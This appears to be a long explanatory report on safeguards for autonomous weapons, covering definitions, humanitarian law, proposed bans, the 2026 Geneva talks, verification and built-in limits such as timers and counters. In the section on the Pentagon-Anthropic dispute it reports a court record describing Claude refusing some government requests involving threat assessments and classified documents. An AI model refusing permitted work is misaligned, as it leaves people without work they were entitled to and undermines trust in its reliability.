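# Safeguards for the Accountable Use of Autonomous Weapons

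## What autonomous weapons are and what safeguards must achieve

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. It need not use artificial intelligence. Naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles on their own are autonomous weapons, and some definitions also include landmines. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mostly to stop missiles or to attack radars and warships in places with few or no civilians. The range of targets and settings is now widening. Cheap drones with onboard image recognition fly over roads and cities in Ukraine, and both sides in that war are working on drones that pick their own targets.

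Governments have debated autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. When the treaty's review conference closed in November 2026, the Turkish news outlet Anews described governments as still divided between many that want new binding rules and others that consider existing international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, an adequate framework. Both camps accept that this law already binds anyone who uses an autonomous weapon, but they disagree about what else is needed to make people obey it. The proposed safeguards include outright bans, design, testing, legal review, training, approval, limits on each mission, records, and responsibility for unlawful harm. Which weapons these safeguards should cover depends on how autonomous weapons are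 defined, and definitions differ.

### The American and Red Cross definitions

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the department's policy on the subject. It sorts weapons by the part an operator plays in choosing the target:

- An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
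- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements", including when the weapon fails, before unacceptable damage occurs.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

To engage a target is to use force against it. Supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons because they too can attack without anyone's approval. A semi-autonomous weapon can track and identify possible targets, rank the ones an operator has chosen, time the shot and guide itself to the target, but the operator still chooses what to attack. The operator may choose a group of targets only if it is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a general category such as any tank of a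 certain model.

A June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. No replacement appears to be public, so this report uses the January 2023 wording.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to strengthen humanitarian law, uses nearly the same core definition. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After someone activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensor readings match a target profile, such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. In the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, ICRC adviser Neil Davison says that the vehicle or the victim therefore triggers the strike, and that the person who activated the weapon does not know exactly what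 it will hit, when or where.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 and the ICRC treat some borderline weapons differently. The directive does not apply to mines, whereas the ICRC counts them as crude autonomous weapons and draws on their history when it argues for a treaty. Munitions that find their target after launch are harder to classify. The ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions and some loitering munitions (drones that circle until a target appears, then dive on it) as autonomous, but not weapons that only lock on to a target somebody defined beforehand. The Pentagon calls a homing munition semi-autonomous even if it locks on after launch, provided the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. The same missile could plausibly count as autonomous under one definition but not the other.

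Some critics find both definitions far too broad. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the wording covers anti-radar missiles and landmines and, read literally, trained combat dogs. They also identify a flaw that matters more for safeguards. A weapon that "can" select and engage targets is one that works, so a rule built on that word might, on a strict reading, not cover a malfunctioning weapon. Their own base definition adds "if properly functioning" to avoid this problem. They also object to the definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons that the UN's group of governmental experts agreed in 2026. It requires that the weapon can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", which even a weapon aimed purely at objects can do through falling debris.

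*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argues for a still wider definition. It says the directive should cover the software that assigns targets to a fleet of drones, because the lethal decision is increasingly made there. The ICRC's definition deliberately excludes software that only advises people.

A broad definition is the safer starting point for safeguards, because a weapon that falls outside a narrow one may escape the extra checks altogether. The definition decides only which weapons deserve scrutiny, and that scrutiny can be light for a missile-defence gun and heavy for a drone that hunts people. Even Lundgren and Wood accept that a broad definition is useful for setting basic norms.

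### Four weapons, sorted

The Harpy is an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that detects enemy radar emissions and attacks their source without a person choosing the particular radar. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an essay on the US national-security law site Just Security, calls the Harpy arguably autonomous under the directive. The drone also fits the ICRC's definition, with the radar signal as its target profile.

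A ship's close-in defence gun fires at missiles in the last moments before they strike, when there may be no time for a sailor to approve each shot. Because the sailor can watch the gun and stop it, the Pentagon classes it as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The ICRC classes it simply as an autonomous weapon, although its supervision and narrow range of targets already provide some of the limits the ICRC wants. In practice, the distinction matters because the Pentagon does not require its senior review for supervised guns that defend crewed ships against such attacks.

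The classification of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, depends on how it is operated as well as on its hardware. According to Just Security, it can recognise and track targets and could carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", meaning a supervisor who can step in. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve or abort each attack. Operated that way, the drone is semi-autonomous, and the ICRC's definition would not cover it either. The evidence for that practice is Anduril's own account, and a later customer could loosen the combination of design and operating rules that keeps the drone in its category.

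There is pressure to loosen such rules. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, quotes a warning in revised US targeting doctrine that future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

The V2U, a Russian attack drone, is the hardest to classify because the people who know how it works have not explained it publicly. Ukrainian intelligence describes it as an autonomous loitering munition that Russia first deployed in February 2025. *Угроза будущего* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site Telegraf, gives the most useful physical evidence. Early captured drones carried a modem for remote control over the mobile phone network. By September 2025, the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov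 was examining one with no communication link.

Without a link, nobody could supervise or stop the drone in flight, but a crew could still have chosen its target before launch. To determine whether the drone chose its own target, an investigator would need to know whether the software was set to look for one particular building or for any vehicle on a road. Beskrestnov reports attacks on crowds at a market and thinks the drone could patrol a road in search of targets. CSIS holds that nobody has yet fielded full autonomy on the drone itself and that the V2U comes closest, but by its standard the drone must also plan its route and decide how to strike. Under the directive, a weapon only has to be able to select and engage targets, and on present evidence the V2U probably can.

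Newer wreckage may be better evidence. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian winged drone, apparently heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that Russia lets software choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of New York Times reporting. They found the object-recognition code unencrypted and still readable, as Katola reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026). Beskrestnov, who now advises Ukraine's defence ministry, is more cautious about the war overall. In tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*, a Croatian report mostly about the larger Shahed-type drones, he says both sides are in the early stages of testing independent target choice in combat.

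### The tanks that scatter

A weapons analyst quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of its Hornet drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto military targets as they find them. If that is accurate, the operator has chosen an area and a type of target, but not a specific target group.

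Just Security gives a clearer example. Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade sends a swarm of drones to destroy it. At launch the swarm is semi-autonomous, because the commander has chosen a particular formation. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for tanks one by one, they may be unable to tell which belonged to the formation and which arrived later, so in effect they are searching for any tank, which is a class of target. The enemy's movement has arguably turned a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, with no change to its hardware or software.

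The directive requires weapons to complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or ask an operator for more input. This works if the commander set tight limits. If the order was loose, nobody can say whether the weapons exceeded it, and according to Just Security, it would probably be unclear whether to hold the commander responsible for an unlawful strike that followed. A label assigned when a weapon is built or bought is therefore not enough, and some safeguards have to apply to each use.

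### The three rules of humanitarian law

Three rules of humanitarian law govern any attack, whatever the weapon.

Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. A sensor that detects lorries may be unable to tell one carrying shells, which is a lawful target, from the same model carrying flour, which is not. The ICRC regards objects that are military only because of how they are used as especially ill-suited to target profiles. Warships are much easier to profile because they are military by nature.

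Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander may destroy a lone tank in a field. If the crew parks it against a full apartment block, the tank remains a military objective, but destroying it there may well be unlawful. Correctly recognising a tank is therefore not enough to determine whether an attack on it is lawful.

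Precaution requires people to take feasible steps to spare civilians, both before and during an attack. If a supply depot is next to a market, the planner might wait until the market closes. If a crowd turns up anyway, the planner should call off the strike.

The ICRC reads these rules as requiring human judgement about a particular context. This is hard to do with an autonomous weapon, because a user who does not know which target it will hit has to assess in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. The ICRC concludes that this is possible only under strict limits. The Pentagon also places the legal duties on the people who authorise, direct and operate the weapon, but its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which varies with the weapon and the setting and does not require approval of each attack. Many states and campaigners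 prefer a standard of "meaningful human control".

### What accountability requires

Holding someone to account for an attack requires an identifiable person who had authority over the use of the weapon, not just some involvement in it. That person must have known enough to foresee the weapon's likely effects and been able to limit them, by setting bounds before launch or by stopping the weapon afterwards. There must also be a record that other people can examine.

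Each condition can fail while the others hold. An engineer may know that the image recogniser confuses buses with troop carriers but have no say in where the army sends the drone, while a commander who could keep it away from a bus route may never have heard of the problem. People can control a drone with no radio link only before launch, so accountability depends on what the commander knew and decided then. The readable code from Zaporizhzhia is a partial record. It may show what that drone was programmed to look for, but by itself it cannot identify who launched it or what that person had been told.

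Support for these conditions extends beyond those who want a treaty. Directive 3000.09 requires Pentagon staff to remain responsible for AI in weapons, operators and commanders to understand what a weapon's autonomy can and cannot do, operators to have clear procedures for switching functions off, and relevant personnel to be able to audit the technology and its data. A separate dispute is whether autonomy can create a responsibility gap, in which someone is wrongfully killed and nobody can fairly be blamed.

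### Four sources of harm

The directive uses one word, "failure", for nearly everything that can go wrong, from coding errors and operator mistakes to jamming and unexpected situations on the battlefield. Separating these causes makes it easier to choose safeguards.

A technical error occurs when the weapon does not work as its makers intended, such as when its target recognition system mistakes a tractor for a tank or its steering fails. The Pentagon defines minimising failure as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the aims of the mission, so it does not promise to eliminate technical errors.

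The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) argues that deliberate enemy interference, including hacking, spoofing (feeding the weapon false signals) and other deceptive countermeasures, makes autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Even a weapon with an excellent test record can mistake a decoy for a target if the tests didn't include that kind of decoy.

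People can misuse an autonomous weapon that works as designed, by sending it against civilians or using it in a way its approval did not cover. Making the weapon more accurate does not prevent this and may increase the harm. Before the Geneva conference, the UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminals, who are not subject to any ministry's review.

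Finally, people who are trying to obey the law may use a sound weapon in unsuitable conditions. An anti-radar drone that is safe over open sea could be dangerous near a civilian airport, because it might attack the airport's radars.

Outside observers often cannot tell why an autonomous weapon attacked civilians. The reported attacks on market crowds could have been deliberate, or they could have resulted from a recognition error or from launching a drone into a town with too broad a target profile. A deliberate attack calls for prosecution, a recognition error for retesting, and a broad target profile for tighter mission limits.

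No single safeguard deals with all four, and safeguards apply at different times. In the American system, legal review and senior approval both take place before formal development and again before fielding, and monitoring continues once the weapon is in service.

| Stage | Safeguards that act then | Harm they chiefly address |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | Prohibitions, early legal review, first approval | Misuse; weapons too unpredictable to use lawfully |
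| Development | Design limits, testing | Technical error; enemy interference |
| Before fielding | Full legal review, operator training, second approval | Errors that testing exposed; misuse through ignorance |
| Each mission | Limits on targets, area and time; supervision where a link exists | Unsuitable conditions; enemy interference |
| After use | Records, monitoring, audit, investigation of people and states | Misuse; errors that would otherwise recur |

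## Deciding which weapons and uses to forbid

The earliest way to prevent harm from an autonomous weapon is to agree not to build or use it. The proposal with the widest backing among governments, which diplomats call the two-tier approach, would ban the autonomous weapons that nobody could use acceptably and restrict the rest. Its supporters restated it in a *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), addressed to the UN expert group that was drafting possible rules.

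### The two bans

The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, and autonomous weapons that target people.

The ban on unpredictable weapons would cover a drone that kept learning in the field, so that what it treated as a tank changed from week to week. The ban adds little to existing law, because humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the ban as a way of putting that prohibition into practice. It would help reviewers because they could ask whether anyone can foresee what the weapon will strike, without first defining "indiscriminate" for software.

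The ban on targeting people would be new law. The ICRC's wording covers any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines. It also covers weapons whose target profiles represent people in some other way. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A wounded man lying in a ditch may give a heat sensor much the same reading as a man lying in ambush. The ICRC also fears that armed groups would acquire or modify these weapons, and that police forces would end up with them, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

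All other autonomous weapons would stay legal under restrictions. The most important restriction on targets would limit these weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon that recognises buses cannot detect when the bus stops being a lawful target. An autonomous weapon could still attack a tank and kill the crew, because its target profile describes the tank rather than the crew.

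The ban on targeting people would be much weaker without the restriction on objects. Suppose a weapon is set to attack motorcycles because enemy soldiers ride them. Formally it targets an object, but in effect it targets the riders. The restriction would rule this weapon out, since a motorcycle is not military by nature. If negotiators accepted the ban but dropped the restriction, the weapon might well be legal.

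Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaigners, draws the line slightly differently. It wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A drone with no radio link might behave very predictably and still fall under the ban, depending on whether choices made before launch count as control.

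### The argument from dignity

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, made a moral case against autonomous weapons to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013, and others have developed it since. The argument is that human dignity forbids treating people as mere objects. To kill someone without treating them as an object, somebody has to consider whether that person should die, understand what the death means and be free to hold back. According to the argument, a machine that matches sensor readings to a profile does none of this, so it wrongs the person it kills, even if they are an enemy soldier whom a human could lawfully have shot.

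Critics of the dignity argument reply that war has always killed people anonymously. A gunner who shells a trench does not think about each man in it, and few people say that the shell violates the men's dignity in some special way. Defenders answer that the gunner at least chose that trench at that moment. They can accept that landmines are open to the same objection, since most states have banned anti-personnel mines.

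A harder reply to answer is that the commander who activates the weapon does decide. The dispute is then about how specific that decision has to be. A commander who sends drones against a formation of tanks has thought about the people in it, if only as a group, but one who orders a week-long search of a province for anyone carrying a rifle has not thought about anyone in particular. If that is right, the wrong is a matter of degree and depends as much on the limits of the mission as on the design of the weapon.

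The argument from dignity also seems to justify a broader ban than the ICRC proposes. The crew of a tank have as much dignity as the infantry walking beside it, and an autonomous weapon can destroy the tank without anyone having considered the dignity of either. Anyone who accepts the argument must either extend the ban to crewed vehicles and ships, or explain why targeting a profile of a human body is worse than targeting a profile of the machine around it. The ICRC's practical point about wounded and surrendering soldiers is probably a better reason for the ban, because people can accept it without agreeing about dignity, and tests could in principle prove it wrong.

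### Legal judgement, and Arkin's reply

Another argument against autonomous weapons is that obeying the law of war requires judgements that machines cannot make. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, gives a precise version based on the attacker's duty to verify the target. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and identifying the particular person or object to attack. A person who chooses the target can finish all four before launch. If the weapon chooses it, nobody knows at launch what it will attack, so the duty remains unfulfilled until the weapon has found something.

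National practice supports this reading, according to *Target Selection by Machines*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy. The American law-of-war manual requires confirmation that the object under attack is the intended target, and the Norwegian manual instructs planners to locate "the right person".

The law, however, requires attackers to do only what is feasible. Knowing which target a missile will strike adds little if a commander has good reason to believe that a stretch of sea holds only enemy warships, but it adds a great deal in a town. Sari's argument is therefore strong against using weapons that search for targets where civilians live, and much weaker against autonomous weapons in general.

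Basing a permanent ban on what machines cannot do now is also risky. Image recognition has improved quickly and will go on improving. Proportionality is a harder problem, and only partly a technical one. There is no agreed scale for comparing civilian deaths with military advantage, and experienced lawyers disagree about whether real strikes were proportionate, so engineers have no settled set of right answers for training or testing a system.

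Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and related work that banning autonomous weapons could lead to more civilian deaths. He notes that soldiers break the law because they are frightened, angry, exhausted or out for revenge. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. A robot feels no rage and does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has clearly identified a target. It may also be able to combine information from several sensors faster than a person could. If engineers can build the legal rules into it as well, a robot might break them less often than soldiers do. Arkin wants robots to do better than people, not to be perfect, and he has backed a moratorium until they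 can.

Much of this benefit does not require autonomy. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone is already out of danger and can also wait before firing. The fair comparison for an autonomous weapon is a person using good sensors from a safe place, not a terrified young soldier at a checkpoint. Emotions also lead some soldiers to refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas a machine attacks whatever its settings allow. A fault in a target recogniser is also present in every drone that carries it, unlike the panic of a single soldier.

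Nobody has published field data that would settle whether Arkin's claim is true, such as civilian deaths per attack for autonomous and human-controlled weapons in similar conditions. His claim justifies continued testing, but it is a poor reason to assume that the weapons have already passed. A Russian delegate in Geneva nonetheless made a similar argument in September 2026, saying that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm that humanitarian law exists to prevent.

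### What the expert group agreed

The Group of Governmental Experts, in which the treaty's 128 member states can take part, spent 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on what its mandate called "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026. (The chair had literally ordered the clock stopped, and Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) puts the actual finish in the early hours of the next day.) The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the result to a preparatory meeting the following week, in a session that the UN transcribed as *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. By this account, the elements:

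- define lethal autonomous weapon systems;
- affirm that international humanitarian law applies to them, along with related prohibitions and regulations;
- require control and human judgement, to ensure that their use complies with the law of armed conflict, and specify how people exercise them;
- list measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, so that people can understand its use and expected effects in different circumstances;
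- set out measures on responsibility and accountability.

The definition is more demanding than it looks. Before the adoption, the chair stated for the record how the group understood it, as the United Nations transcript of 4 September shows. The definition is based on what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or main function, and the group had considered and rejected wording based on those. Much like the Pentagon's directive, it excludes a weapon only if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves chosen a specific group of targets, not just a class. It would therefore cover the drones that search for any tank after the formation has scattered.

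The chair's draft lost some of its restrictions as delegations sought consensus. An earlier version had limited autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. The July 2026 draft dropped that limit and contained no ban on targeting people. It still prohibited the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, and called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. On 3 September the chair removed another paragraph, which Austria said had dealt with manufacturing among other things. In the session transcribed as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but that "should" might weaken duties that already bind them.

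More was cut from the text in the last two days. Brazil told the preparatory meeting that the final version had lost its references to reliability, predictability and traceability, and that it failed to recognise the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Cuba complained that ethical considerations had also been removed. France was happier and saw "clear prohibitions" in the text. These states may have expected different things, because a text can restate what the law already forbids without adding to it. Türkiye insisted on that reading, stating for the record that every "must" reflected only existing obligations and that each state remained bound only by the treaties it had joined.

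Neither of the ICRC's two bans appears to have survived in the form the ICRC wanted. But the group did get states to accept a definition after a decade of argument, and it got the United States to accept the word "control". In March 2026 the American delegation refused the phrase "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). In September the delegation praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as an important advance.

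### The November conference

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and had to decide what to do with this text. According to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a legally binding agreement. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion would not settle the questions the last one had left open. Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch (2026) asked for a one-year negotiating mandate. They feared armies would come to depend on these weapons before any rules existed, and blamed years of stalemate on states that had used the consensus rule to block progress.

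The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The two countries share only some of their reasons.

American officials argue that humanitarian law already requires human judgement where it matters, in applying the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution. They reject a single threshold of human control for every weapon, because a gun that defends a base against incoming drones may need less human input than a loitering munition over a city. They also argue that a fixed standard would handicap armies that obey it against enemies that do not. In September the US delegation asked for several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, and for voluntary exchanges in which states would describe their own practice.

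Russia sees no convincing case for any preventive ban or restriction on autonomous weapons. It accepts that human control over them matters but wants each state to decide what form that control takes, which leaves other states with very little to hold Russia to.

The American argument about varied weapons is good, and the two-tier approach partly reflects it by restricting most weapons instead of banning them. The claim that a flexible standard will preserve real human judgement is weaker. The Lieber Institute essay on the US position discusses Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed people as targets during the war in Gaza, and describes operators who spent about twenty seconds on each one before approving a strike. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, since people approved the attacks, and the rules for its use differed from American ones, but it is evidence that a requirement for human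 judgement can become a formality under pressure. A treaty that required human approval without specifying what approval involves would have the same weakness.

Singapore, which would like binding rules eventually, raised a different objection. It argued that a premature treaty could fall short of what its supporters want, because it would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons refused to join. Supporters can point to the landmine ban, which many people still consider worth having even though several major powers never joined.

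The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop". A News reported that the group of experts now has two years to elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding instrument "is still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that in October, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered-down.

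The two years of talks may produce a protocol, a political declaration or nothing, because the experts work by consensus and a single state can block agreement. If one does, supporters of new rules could negotiate elsewhere without the objectors, as governments did to ban landmines and cluster munitions. India, South Korea and South Africa have warned against splitting the talks in this way. In the meantime, no new international rule restricts autonomous weapons.

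### How anyone could check a ban

If states agreed on a ban, inspectors could not verify it by counting and measuring equipment, a method that works reasonably well for missile silos and warships. A drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that attacks on its own can have the same airframe, camera, processor and warhead, and may differ only in a single setting. The same is true of a gun that its crew can stop and one that they can't. An army could change the software across a whole fleet in a night and change it back before inspectors arrived.

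The capability test in the September definition helps a little, because a weapon that can attack without an operator counts as autonomous even if its owner promises always to keep someone at the controls. But it is unclear what "capable" covers. If it includes anything a software update could add, then almost any armed drone with a camera and a decent processor is covered. If it excludes such additions, the owner can keep the weapon outside the definition until a war begins and then install the update. France and the United States both listed the review of modified weapons among the questions that the group had left unfinished.

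The most direct check would be to read the software, but states are unlikely to allow it. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the experts' report should require anyone to share source code or training data. Even a state that shared its code would have to prove that the drones at the front were running the version it had shown.

Investigators can also examine captured weapons. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia carried object-recognition code that investigators could still read. If targeting people were banned, software that can label a person would be a useful clue, but it would not prove a violation, because a weapon might recognise people in order to avoid them. Investigators would have to show that the label could trigger an attack, which would be much harder if the code were encrypted.

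Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, both physicists, proposed a way round the secrecy problem in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). They would have states prove afterwards that a person had controlled a given attack, without opening up their weapons beforehand. The core of the procedure is simple:

1. For each engagement, the army records what the operator saw, what the operator ordered and when.
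2. A computer turns the record into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing even one character of the record would produce a different hash.
3. The army keeps the record secret and gives the hash to an international body, which can learn nothing about the attack from it.
4. If an attack later looks suspicious, the body asks for that one record, computes its hash again and compares the two.

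A match proves that nobody has altered the record since the army handed over the hash. A state that had used an unsupervised weapon could hide this only by refusing to produce the record, which would look suspicious, or by having forged one before it knew anyone would ask. The state would still keep most of its military secrets. Building a recorder that armies can rely on is a separate engineering problem.

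The proposal has serious limits. A hash proves that a record is unchanged, but the record could have been false when it was sealed. An army could automatically generate false operator commands and seal those. It could also fail to register an attack, and inspectors would notice only if someone could tie the wreckage or damage to a particular weapon at a particular time, which would be hard in a war with thousands of drone strikes a day. A record of someone pressing a button does not show that the person understood the picture on the screen. The scheme also applies only to states that join it, and armed groups will never join.

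Sealed records are therefore more useful for checking how a state used a weapon than for checking what it owns. This favours rules about use, such as a ban on attacking people no operator selected, over rules about possession. A treaty can also do some good without inspectors. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, under the same convention, has no inspection system, and armies have not made such lasers a standard weapon. But autonomous drones look likely to be more useful than blinding lasers ever were, so states would be far more tempted to cheat.

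### When the supplier forbids the use

A company that sells AI to an army can also write a prohibition into its contract, without needing consensus among states in Geneva. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tested this approach.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 but would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 12 January 2026 the Pentagon announced a new AI strategy that favoured fewer limits on its use. The strategy set up seven fast-moving projects, including one to find and scale up new ways of using AI in combat, and required officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that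 the six-page document did not mention the ethical use of AI, but also did not explicitly withdraw existing policy on human control.

Anthropic's stated reason for refusing was that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes the refusal as lasting until the models could be trusted not to hit civilians or friendly soldiers. Because this objection depends on what machines can do, better models could eventually remove it, but they would not remove the dignity argument in the same way.

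The Pentagon's reason also concerned reliability, but of a different kind: commanders needed to know that the software would do any lawful task they gave it. According to PJ Media, the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments and classified documents. An army that builds a tool into its planning has an interest in knowing that it won't stop working halfway through an operation.

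Talks failed, and on 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The same day, the Pentagon reached a deal with Anthropic's rival OpenAI. OpenAI's head of national security defended the deal by saying that the models would run only in the cloud. An autonomous weapon has to process what it senses on board, so a model available only over a network could not be built into one. The cloud restriction is a stronger barrier than a promise, at least for a drone that flies without a communications link, but it does not prevent the use of models in earlier stages of targeting. Hiebert cites press reports that US forces used Claude for intelligence assessments and strike planning in Iran within hours of the ban, through a larger military system called Maven. A rule against autonomous weapons does not cover such work when people still order the strikes.

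Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the rulings conflict. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled one designation unlawful. The statute behind it defines a supply-chain risk largely in terms of adversaries who might sabotage government systems. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a broader statute that covers disruption by "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge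 Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing, according to PJ Media, that the majority had stretched "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant.

After the September ruling, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The rest of the federal government could still use Claude, and the San Francisco ruling remained in effect. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

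A customer can get around a supplier's ban by buying from a competitor that doesn't impose one, and the Pentagon found such a competitor in a day. The ban also covers only that supplier's product, and a small image recogniser on a cheap drone does not need a model like Claude. Bills before Congress would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from. The Washington ruling creates another difficulty for companies. Built-in restrictions let a supplier enforce its terms, but the majority relied partly on Anthropic's statement that it builds them into Claude to justify excluding the company. A company could rely on its contract alone, but it would then be trusting a customer whose classified work it mostly cannot see.

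## Building limits into the weapon

Engineers can build an autonomous weapon with limits that hold even when nobody is watching it. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, describes limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the weapon's effects, plus fail-safes that shut the weapon down if it exceeds its limits or malfunctions. A commander can tighten these limits for a particular attack but cannot loosen them beyond what the design allows.

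American policy already requires some of these limits. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that it limited only how long a weapon could take over an engagement. The 2023 version added a limit on area, so the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and space. However, the directive sets no maximum time or area.

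### Clocks, counters and boundaries

The simplest limit is a timer. When it runs out, a circuit cuts power to the trigger, whatever the software is doing. This keeps a weapon launched over an empty road at noon from attacking refugees who use the road that evening. An enemy can do little to interfere with a clock sealed inside the weapon. Timers mostly fail because people set them for too long, or because the designers never decided what a flying weapon should do when its time is up.

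A counter can cap the number of attacks. A drone that blows itself up on impact can attack only once, but a gun or a drone carrying several bombs needs a cap to keep it from repeating a recognition error again and again. Caps work badly for swarms. If the order allows ten attacks and fifty drones are searching, each drone must receive messages about the others' attacks, which jamming can block, so arming only ten of the drones is more reliable.

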